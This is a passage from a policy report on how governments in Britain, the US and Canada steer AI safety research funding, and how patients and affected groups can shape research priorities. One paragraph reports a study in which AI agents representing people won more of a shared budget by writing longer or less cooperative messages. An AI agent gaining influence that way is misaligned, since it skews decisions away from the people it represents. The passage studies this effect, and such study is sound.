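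On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the centre would support American innovation while checking that AI systems were secure.

The agreement is better evidence of steering than the new name, because it specified what partners should work on. Both governments continued to support technical safety research. The US programme AI Forge, for instance, funds work on interpretability and control. But both governments moved away from research on discrimination, and the US government also moved away from research on misinformation.

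Deciding which harms matter most is a political choice, and the British government made it openly. The American change is harder to defend, partly because the public learned of it from a journalist. An agency can legitimately ask researchers to measure political bias in AI models, but telling them to reduce "ideological bias" assumes that the bias exists, which the research should establish.

### The minister and the Alan Turing Institute

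Kyle went further with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is a charity with its own trustees, but its core grant of £100 million over five years, agreed in 2024, comes through one of UKRI's agencies. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking for a new focus on defence and national security. He also suggested that the institute needed leaders with relevant backgrounds, and that the government might review its long-term funding the following year.

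The institute replied that it shared the government's ambitions and was already working on national security. More than 90 of its staff had signed a letter criticising the leadership in late 2024, months before Kyle wrote. In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator of charities in England and Wales, about how the institute was run, and warned that the threat to its funding could make it collapse.

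Jean Innes, the chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. The institute then moved its programme towards defence and national security, and closed or handed over dozens of projects that did not fit.

Kyle had a reasonable case for asking the institute to work on defence, since the public pays for the institute and defence is a proper purpose for public research. Asking for different leaders is closer to interference, because choosing a charity's chief executive is the trustees' job. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to Innes's departure, because she had already lost the confidence of many of her staff.

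The Haldane principle did not protect the institute. Section 103 covers grants and directions to UKRI, so it did not apply to a letter sent to a charity's chair. Kyle could influence the institute without cancelling anything, because trustees who expect a funding review can work out what the minister would like to see by then.

### The American grant order

On 7 August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It makes a "senior appointee" in each agency, usually a political appointee, responsible for reviewing new calls and awards. In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, written for a federation of American biology societies, Seger (2025) called the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), career experts and peer reviewers used to oversee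 grants, judging them on merit, impact and the purpose Congress had set, but under the order political appointees check that awards fit the agency's priorities and "the national interest", and peer review is only advisory.

Many reviewers, including those on the CIFAR council, were already formally advisers. The order still makes a practical difference because it directs appointees not to routinely defer to reviewers, and an advisory council's power depends on that deference. If the Canadian ministry put a similar instruction in its agreement with CIFAR, the council could lose most of its influence even if its members and meetings stayed the same.

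The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, proposed a 412-page rule in May 2026 to make these changes binding. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reported that appointees would have to approve every research award and that agencies could end a grant at their own discretion. Researchers could charge a conference to a grant only if the agency had expressly approved it in the grant. They would also need case-by-case permission to work with partners abroad, which would be awkward for AI safety, where an American university might easily have partners in Montreal and London.

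OMB defended the rule as a correction, accusing the Biden administration of using grants to pursue a "woke" agenda that favoured certain identity groups. Opponents replied that appointees could not judge scientific merit and would reward loyalty. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warned that industries with political connections would gain "a functional veto" over research into the risks of their products. This prediction applies to AI as much as to chemicals, since AI developers also have political connections.

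The proposed change to federal grant rules drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and 47 senators wrote to OMB's director to object, according to Gillies's *Senators Demand Trump Administration Stop Plans* (2026). Congress then temporarily blocked the rule in a bill to keep the government open. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September. OMB may not issue this rule, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Agencies can still end grants under existing terms.

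In November the American Institute of Biological Sciences urged its supporters to ask Congress to extend the block on the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) proposed grants rule (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). Another campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would renew the block.

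The order's own effect is difficult to isolate. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has ended more than a thousand grants since its last confirmed director resigned in April 2025, according to *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026). But mass terminations had begun months before the order, and courts had already found some of those at other agencies illegal. Vergano reports that people saw the order as a response to those rulings. If so, its main effect may be to make future terminations easier to defend in court.

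### The National Science Board

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation (NSF). The board advises the president and Congress and approves NSF's largest awards. Presidents appoint its members, usually 25 academics and industry leaders, to staggered six-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all. On 24 April 2026, all 22 sitting members received an email sent on President Trump's behalf that ended their appointments immediately (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*).

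The White House gave a legal reason for firing the National Science Board, according to *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2026). It said a 2021 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Arthrex*, raised doubts about whether people whom the Senate had not confirmed could use the board's powers, and that it wanted to work with Congress to update the law. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, found this puzzling. Dismissing the members does not solve the problem, because new members would have the same powers and the same kind of appointment.

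Members of the National Science Foundation (NSF) board needed Senate confirmation until Congress dropped the requirement in 2012. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026), who has spent a career making the case for NSF, argues that this decision did harm in 2026 and that researchers had accepted the change without understanding it. The change saved the Senate some work, but it also gave a later White House an argument for removing the board.

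Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, responded to the dismissals by saying that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the administration's priorities. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, called them a dangerous attack on expertise. Roger Beachy, one of the dismissed members, worried that a new board would take orders from the administration, though he said it was too early to know. By 17 May the White House had not announced when it would name replacements, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026).

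NSF's leadership is also unsettled. Its acting director plans to leave at the end of 2026. A Senate committee scheduled a vote for 18 November on Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, a former health official, but the committee's Republican chair was still undecided two days earlier (Quinn, 2026, *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*). NSF co-leads the council that picks AI Forge's winners, so if the White House in effect runs NSF, it also has a say in which university teams study how to control advanced AI.

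### What "independent" means in Canada

CIFAR calls its AI safety programme "independent", for example in Davidson's account of the first year, but the industry ministry pays for the programme and names priority areas. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the ministry leads, refers to CIFAR's grants as research that "we fund". In practice, "independent" seems to mean that researchers choose their own questions within the ministry's areas and that no minister chooses who receives grants.

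Joel Martin of the National Research Council sits on the council, but his seat is probably the least important of the programme's ties to government. He is one of eleven members, though the others might hesitate to back a project that embarrasses the government in front of one of its officials. CIFAR's wider dependence on federal money is a bigger concern. The government also funds the national AI strategy at CIFAR, including the research chairs held by five of the council's six professors. An executive who hopes to renew that funding has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a small grant, even if no official brings up the funding.

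The government's interests shifted soon after the programme began. In a Canadian Press report of June 2025, the programme's co-director, Catherine Régis, said she worried that governments around the world were turning from AI safety to AI adoption. Canada had created an AI ministry a month earlier and planned to emphasise AI's economic potential at the G7 summit. The new minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed CIFAR's first ten grants partly as a way to build a more productive economy. A year later, the government set a target in its AI strategy to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

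CIFAR's awards show little sign of this shift. The first ten are weak evidence, because applications closed in February 2025, before the AI ministry existed. The later awards, which are stronger evidence, went to two networks, four alignment projects and eight sociotechnical projects, none of which is mainly about helping firms to use AI. The networks study synthetic evidence in court and bias against dialects, and so cover synthetic content and discrimination, which American officials had cut from their partners' agreement.

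This is still an early result. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had awarded about C$4.4 million of its C$27 million in announced grants, so most of the money was left to spend after the shift. Outsiders also cannot see which proposals CIFAR rejected or which ones researchers decided not to write.

The clearest change is in how the government justifies safety research. In the strategy, safety is a way to earn the trust that adoption requires, and trust is "not a brake on innovation". Safety research and adoption can support each other when the findings are reassuring or the faults are easy to fix, but they conflict when a finding gives people a good reason not to use a product. Under the strategy, the government will buy Canadian AI, help Canadian AI companies grow, create a certificate for trustworthy products and pay for "transparent evaluations" of models. No such conflict is public yet,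 but if one of those evaluations found that a Canadian company's system leaked patients' records, the government would have reasons both to publish the result and to delay it.

### Who should have the last word

The argument for political control is that science cannot settle which harms matter most. A computer scientist knows no better than a nurse whether Canada should worry more about fraud against older people or about losing control of advanced AI. Taxpayers fund the research whichever is chosen, and they can vote out a minister who chooses badly but not a reviewer. Reviewers also come from the same community that receives the grants. Gennady Samorodnitsky, a Cornell professor who has had NSF funding, told NPR that the money comes from the government, so the government ultimately decides.

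Research funding has never been free of political aims. Even someone who rejects OMB's account of the Biden years can accept that if one elected government may add social goals to its grant criteria, the next may remove them. Political control also does not always weaken safety research. According to Canada's AI strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The proposal to leave research on human survival for later came from the programme's scientific co-directors, and a minister who followed public opinion might have told them to start with it.

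The argument for independence is that safety research is useful only if researchers can report bad results. Suppose a government pays for tests of 100 AI systems, and the testers find a serious flaw in 20 of them. If they publish everything, all 80 clean reports are correct. If they fear for their funding and report half of the flawed systems as clean, there are 90 clean reports, of which 10 (11%) are wrong. Outsiders can't tell which ones, so a hospital has less reason to trust any of them. A government trying to increase AI adoption by building trust would therefore undermine its own policy.

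The two arguments mostly apply to different decisions. The first supports political control over budgets and broad topics, but ministers have no special insight into whether an experiment worked. The second supports protecting findings and the choice between proposals from political control, without entitling researchers to any particular budget. By this division, the British renaming and Kyle's wish for more defence research were legitimate. Giving political appointees the final say on every American grant was not, because most of those decisions depend on scientific merit.

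The arguments do conflict when a government drops a topic to avoid an unwelcome answer. This does as much damage as suppressing a report and is much harder to prove. A funder can limit the damage by setting money aside for questions outside the official list. If CIFAR reserved a fifth of the roughly C$22.6 million it had not yet announced, the reserve would be about C$4.5 million, enough for 32 projects of C$140,000. The ministry would still control the topics for the other four-fifths.

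### Which safeguards held

Governments tested most of the usual safeguards in 2025 and 2026, and several failed.

| Safeguard | Where a government tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Haldane principle and the Alan Turing Institute | The minister's letter fell outside section 103 |
| Statute | US grant rule | Congress blocked it until 11 December 2026, but terminations could continue |
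| Control of the budget by a legislature | NSF | Congress refused to halve the budget, but NSF still ended grants |
| Multi-year budget | Alan Turing Institute | A possible funding review put pressure on it about a year into a five-year grant |
| Fixed terms | National Science Board | The president dismissed all 22 members |
| Published reasons | Renaming of the UK institute | Critics could respond, but the decision stood |

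Section 103 protects research only against the acts it names, so ministers can get round it by writing a letter or by funding research through their own department. A stronger law would forbid ministers to choose or cancel individual projects, whichever public body held the money. This would also limit their flexibility, so the law would need an exception for awards like the one to LawZero, where the government openly chooses one organisation and is accountable for the choice.

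Control of the budget gives a legislature power over an agency's total funding, but not over how the agency spends it. Widder credits the congressional committees that set NSF's budget with defending it throughout, but they could not make NSF run the same programmes with the same money. In February 2026, NSF's leaders told the board that they wanted to issue fewer calls for proposals, according to the science magazine Eos. A multi-year budget also gives only limited protection. CIFAR's C$27 million dates from before the shift to adoption, which may be one reason why its awards changed so little, but this protection weakens as the renewal date approaches.

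Fixed terms did not protect the National Science Board, and they would be even weaker protection for the CIFAR council, which is not backed by law. They would still be worth having because, if CIFAR published them, it would have to explain why a member had left early. At present, nobody outside would notice an early departure.

A ministry could publish every instruction it gives a funder about topics, people or grants, with the date and the reason. This would take little effort and make it possible to tell legitimate direction from interference. A determined government would give harmless-sounding reasons, but officials who have to write a reason down know that a journalist or an auditor may later compare it with their emails, which probably discourages some of the less visible pressure.

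Freedom to publish is the most valuable safeguard for safety research because it protects the findings themselves. If the sociologist's grant agreement lets her publish without anyone's permission, a minister can end her funding but cannot hide what she has already found about the benefits office. The freedom needs limits in this field, since a team that finds a way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon should not post the instructions online. CIFAR's agreements could give the ministry 30 days' notice of a publication and let it ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker. Someone outside the ministry would need to rule on each request, because the officials who want a passage removed may be the ones it embarrasses.

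## Representing the public and affected groups

Ministers and companies influence safety research by funding it. The people AI systems affect have no funding to offer, and few of them sit on research councils such as CIFAR's.

Different groups have different stakes in AI safety. Employers can use AI to monitor workers, who may have no way to check its judgements. A patient may act on a chatbot's bad advice. Indigenous communities want control over data about themselves. Small firms buy systems they cannot afford to test. CIFAR wrote in November 2024 that a lack of confidence in AI safety was keeping many Canadian businesses from adopting AI.

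Neglect is easiest to measure for languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 113 of the 144 safety datasets in one survey were only in English. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined how well "multilingual" datasets cover African languages. In one dataset, the Hausa translations fell below the creators' quality threshold, while the Swahili ones passed comfortably, which suggests that better work could close the gap. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either group of African languages they studied. A developer could therefore advertise a model as safe in a dozen languages without testing it on any question about suicide written by a Hausa speaker. Most Hausa speakers live in countries with little influence over what Canada or Britain funds.

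### Fairness, knowledge and trust

The fairness argument is that a funder's priorities decide who benefits from research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes priority setting as unavoidably ethical because it involves judging whose interests count. Experts also disagree about which risks are most concerning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, each could name three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. Only 26.8% chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone chose at random.

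Affected people know things that experts don't. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, argues that critical information about AI risks is spread across many groups. For example, a sociologist studying voice-cloning fraud might plan to find victims through police reports. A retired man who lost money to this kind of fraud could tell her that he was too ashamed to call the police, so her method would miss people like him.

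The third reason to include the public is trust. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Including the public might increase trust in safety research, but that is desirable only if the research deserves to be trusted.

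Different reasons for including the public call for different people. If the aim is fairness, a group should choose its own representative. If the aim is knowledge, the funder needs someone with the right experience, even if that person isn't typical of the group. If the aim is trust, people chosen by lot may be more convincing than campaigners. A funder that appoints one "public member" for all three purposes will probably serve none of them well.

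### Four ways to include people

| Method | What affected people can influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full seats on the council | Priorities and individual grants | Specialists can outvote them |
| Separate advisory panel | Whatever the funder asks the panel about | The council can ignore the advice |
| Consultation before a call | The topics in the call | No say over which proposals win |
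| Reserved money | Nothing directly, unless they can apply | Researchers usually control the projects |

A funder can combine these methods. The Forge AHEAD Center, an American health research programme, sends each proposal both to scientists and to two members of a community advisory board, according to *The Forge AHEAD Center Pilot Plus program*. The board's chair then joins the scientists' meeting, so the chair can speak up if the scientists overlook the community's comments.

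CIFAR reserved money for social scientists and humanities scholars through a call in October 2025. The eight projects it funded share just over C$1 million, about 4% of the programme's original C$27 million. The table draws on Davidson's summaries.

| First-named researcher | What the project studies | Role of people outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-François Godbout, Montréal | Whether AI can correct false beliefs among English- and French-speaking Canadians | Take part in experiments |
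| Victoria Lemieux, British Columbia | How Indigenous communities can govern AI and their own data | Help to design and test the system |
| Clemens Possnig, Waterloo | Voting methods that let communities steer a model's behaviour | None described |
| Semra Sevi, Toronto | Whether repeated chats with one chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single chat | Answer surveys |
| Matt Ratto, Toronto | How to build AI agents that understand social norms and institutions | None described |
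| Jesse Perla, British Columbia | How to certify AI for professional roles, such as those in health care and finance | None described |
| Michael Inzlicht, Toronto | Whether displays of empathy by AI lead to misplaced trust and worse medical decisions | Take part in experiments |
| Seth Wynes, Waterloo | Whether automated checks can protect public consultations from biased AI | Answer surveys and deliberate in small groups |

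In half of these projects, members of the public mainly supply data. This can produce useful research on their problems, but people who answer a survey about chatbots have no say in whether chatbots were the right subject to study. Only Lemieux's team lists a member by Indigenous nation (Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation). The team also includes a researcher from First Nations University and plans to combine the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace with economic research on how communities manage shared resources.

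CIFAR's call therefore brought in researchers from new disciplines more than it brought in the public or affected groups. A sociologist who interviews warehouse workers can describe their problems well, but they did not choose her and cannot replace her. The workers' union could not have led a project, because CIFAR required lead researchers to hold a faculty post. The British project Public Voices in AI went further and funded work led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory, according to the research symposium UKAIRS.

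Possnig's project could eventually help funders too. Among other techniques, his team will use quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes on a topic uses *n*² credits. A person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one topic or five on each of four. This lets people show how much they care about a topic, but each extra vote on it takes more credits than the last. A Pidgin speaker could use all their credits on language gaps, while someone with milder views could support several topics.

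### Dialects and courts

CIFAR's first two safety networks, with C$700,000 each, involve affected people to different degrees.

The dialect network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, according to Brooks. AI models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so a moderation system may censor a harmless message. The team will build the first bias and safety tests for Pidgin. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities, and a network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models. Those citizens can catch errors that a computer scientist in Ontario would miss, but they joined after CIFAR had approved the topic.

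The courts network is developing a free tool to flag evidence that may have been faked with AI. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* says that people who represent themselves in court are especially exposed because they may lack the means to spot a fake. The team plans to work closely with judges and lawyers, but all seven of its listed members are academics. The one member added since the launch is Mathias Lécuyer, a computer scientist on CIFAR's original council, rather than a judge or someone who had gone to court without a lawyer.

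CIFAR's general rules for such networks require at least one member based in the setting where people will use the result. The Nigerian researchers clearly meet this requirement. A law professor might meet it for a court tool, but works in a law school rather than a courtroom. A litigant who has to question a video without a lawyer could say whether a warning such as "67% likely to be synthetic" helps or just causes panic.

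### Patients on review panels

The best measurements of lay reviewers' influence come from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of studies that compare medical treatments. Its reviewers include patients, carers and other stakeholders, such as doctors and insurers.

In the first funding round of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), in November 2012, 363 scientists scored 480 applications. A second group of 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 other stakeholders then scored applications before and after meeting to discuss them. In *Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review*, Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues (2014) reported that only 13 of the 25 awards with the best final scores had been in the first group's top 25.

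The patients were not necessarily responsible for the other 12, because the second stage also brought in different scientists and a discussion, and grant scores are noisy enough for those changes to matter. Even if two sets of scores for 480 applications had an unusually high correlation of 0.8, only about half of the top 25 in one set would be in the top 25 of the other. The stronger evidence that patients and stakeholders had a distinct perspective is that they agreed little with the lead scientists before the meeting, although the whole panel agreed much more afterwards.

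PCORI later sent each application to two scientists, one patient and one other stakeholder. Scientists scored five criteria, including technical merit. The others had to score only three:

- potential to improve care
- patient-centredness, or whether the study looks at what matters to patients
- engagement, or whether patients and other users help to plan and run it

Panels discussed the applications with the best average scores, about half the total. Half the panel members were scientists, a quarter were patients, and a quarter were other stakeholders, such as practitioners.

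In *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review*, Forsythe, Frank and colleagues analysed 1,312 applications from 2013 to 2015, of which PCORI funded 121. Before discussion, patients and stakeholders gave an average score of 4.2 and scientists gave 4.9, on a scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). This difference gave no applicant an advantage, because every application had the same mix of reviewers. The scientists' rating of technical merit was the best predictor of final scores from all three groups. Applications were also more likely to be funded if patients and stakeholders had highly rated their potential to improve care.

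Patients may have followed the scientists on technical merit because they were convinced or because they felt unable to disagree. *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) reports on 925 survey responses from reviewers. In every round, more than 85% of patients and stakeholders agreed that the scientists were open to their input. Fewer than ten complained that scientists dominated the conversation. About 20 reviewers raised concerns that lay members lacked technical expertise, and a third of those reviewers were patients or stakeholders themselves.

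These results are encouraging, but PCORI's own staff and governors helped run the studies, and reviewers may have been polite about a funder they worked for. The studies had no matching panel without patients, so nobody can say how many of the 121 awards would have been different without them. The studies also didn't test whether the chosen research was more useful.

In a pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, experts reviewed the proposals first, and then a committee of trained community members reviewed them again. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that the university funded nine projects that its usual method would have rejected. The programme later produced six outside grants and seven papers, but the review does not compare the nine projects with those that were not funded.

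### The James Lind Alliance

Patients can also help to choose the questions before anyone writes a proposal. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to do this. It grew out of a mismatch between the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied and those that researchers were studying. *Ethics and health research priority setting* describes its method:

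1. Organisers collect unanswered questions from patients, carers, clinicians and existing research.
2. They merge duplicates and remove questions that research has already answered, which usually leaves 60 to 70.
3. A survey reduces the list to 20 or 30.
4. At a workshop, 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians agree on a top ten.

The survey gives patients and carers, as one group, the same total weight as clinicians, however many people in each group reply. Suppose 900 patients and carers and 100 clinicians respond, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second support a question. Its support would be 26% if all the responses were pooled, but is 50% with equal weighting. Equal weighting also prevents clinicians from outweighing patients and carers when more clinicians reply.

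The alliance excludes drug companies, and researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers, whereas the CHNRI method leaves the scoring of questions to experts. Researchers would gain most from the result, but they also know best what a study can achieve, and excluding them loses that knowledge. In AI safety, a similar exercise on cloned voices might bring together older people, bank staff and fraud investigators, with computer scientists there to answer questions but not to vote.

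The James Lind Alliance has supported more than 200 Priority Setting Partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. Britain's National Institute for Health Research and several charities have used the partnerships' top-ten lists of research priorities in their funding strategies, as *Dutch juvenile idiopathic arthritis patients, carers and clinicians create a research agenda* reports. But a list achieves little if nobody funds the research, and Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) noted in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* that few studies had followed the lists after publication. Their evaluation relied on interviews with 20 people who knew 25 of the partnerships, so it can explain why some lists succeed but not how often they do.

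### Few tests in AI safety

Very few comparable tests exist in AI safety, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given the public a binding say over research grants. An earlier consultation came fairly close. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), in June 2023 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what would make AI safe, with OpenAI as the intended audience. OpenAI did not give participants control over a budget.

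*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, asked 746 people in the United States to divide imaginary budgets among AI policy priorities. On deepfakes, for example, the options were detection tools, public education, penalties and the right to have content removed. Each person tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, being interviewed by an agent that then argued on their behalf, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget.

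On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the personal agent and 6.1 for the single system. People rated direct participation and the personal agent about equally fair. These ratings measure how people felt about the process, not whether they chose good priorities. No participant deliberated with another human.

A separate experiment with simulated people found a more serious problem, that agents could gain influence by writing longer messages. In 6,000 discussions between agents based on Google models, the final budget was on average 6.2 percentage points closer to a participant's preferences than budgets from discussions the participant had not joined. This difference is a rough measure of the value of being represented. Each extra ten words per message brought the budget 0.36 points closer, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 would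 gain about 3.4 points, more than half that value. Less cooperative agents also gained influence. A funder that used such agents would have to limit message length, or people who knew how to instruct an agent would get more of the budget.

### Objections to lay members

A single lay member can be a token. The steering committee in *Patient-Oriented Priorities for Pediatric Erythromelalgia*, a project on a rare pain condition, had one patient and 12 clinicians or researchers, although more patients and parents helped at other stages. If CIFAR added one lay member to its eleven members and averaged everyone's scores, a lay score two points above everyone else's would raise a proposal's average by only 0.17. With PCORI's proportions, lay reviewers and practitioners who all scored it two points higher than the other reviewers would raise the average by one point. Giving lay people more seats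 or a separate score would remedy tokenism.

Deciding who may speak for whom is harder. No patient represents all patients, and one member of the Secwepemc Nation cannot speak for the more than 600 other First Nations in Canada. Choosing people by lot avoids handpicking but can miss small groups. About 5% of Canadians are Indigenous, so a random panel of 12 would have no Indigenous member about 54% of the time. A funder can reserve some places for organisations to fill and draw the rest by lot.

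Many safety proposals are too technical for most people to judge, and a lay reviewer might favour a moving story over a sound experiment. PCORI therefore excused lay reviewers from scoring technical merit. CIFAR could ask them to score only societal impact, which counts for 35% of the total score, and give their average half the weight of that criterion, or 17.5% of the total. If eight people each spent 15 minutes on a summary of each of 60 proposals, the work would take 120 hours. At C$50 an hour, that would cost C$6,000, or about half a percent of what CIFAR awarded in the call. Lay scoring would suit sociotechnical research better than a proposal about the mathematics of training, where the benefit to the public may be too remote for anyone to judge well.

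Delay is also a problem. In *Research priorities for progressive pulmonary fibrosis in the UK*, a James Lind Alliance project, the steering group met 11 times over two years. An AI agenda that took that long could be out of date by the time it was finished. Lighter methods are available, such as the 2023 consultation for OpenAI, which took two weeks. Affected people also know most about harms, which change more slowly than models do. For example, older people will still fear losing their savings after any particular voice-cloning system is obsolete. A funder could consult affected people once a year, between funding calls, and let specialists update the technical questions.

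The last difficulty is secrecy, because a proposal might explain how to get dangerous biological information out of a model, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. This is a good reason to keep some files from both lay reviewers and most professors on the council, since neither group needs the details. A lay panel can judge whether research on biological misuse deserves more money than research on fraud without reading any dangerous instructions. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent people in discussions that involve confidential information. They did not test this, and a person who cannot see the information has no good way to check whether the agent argued well.
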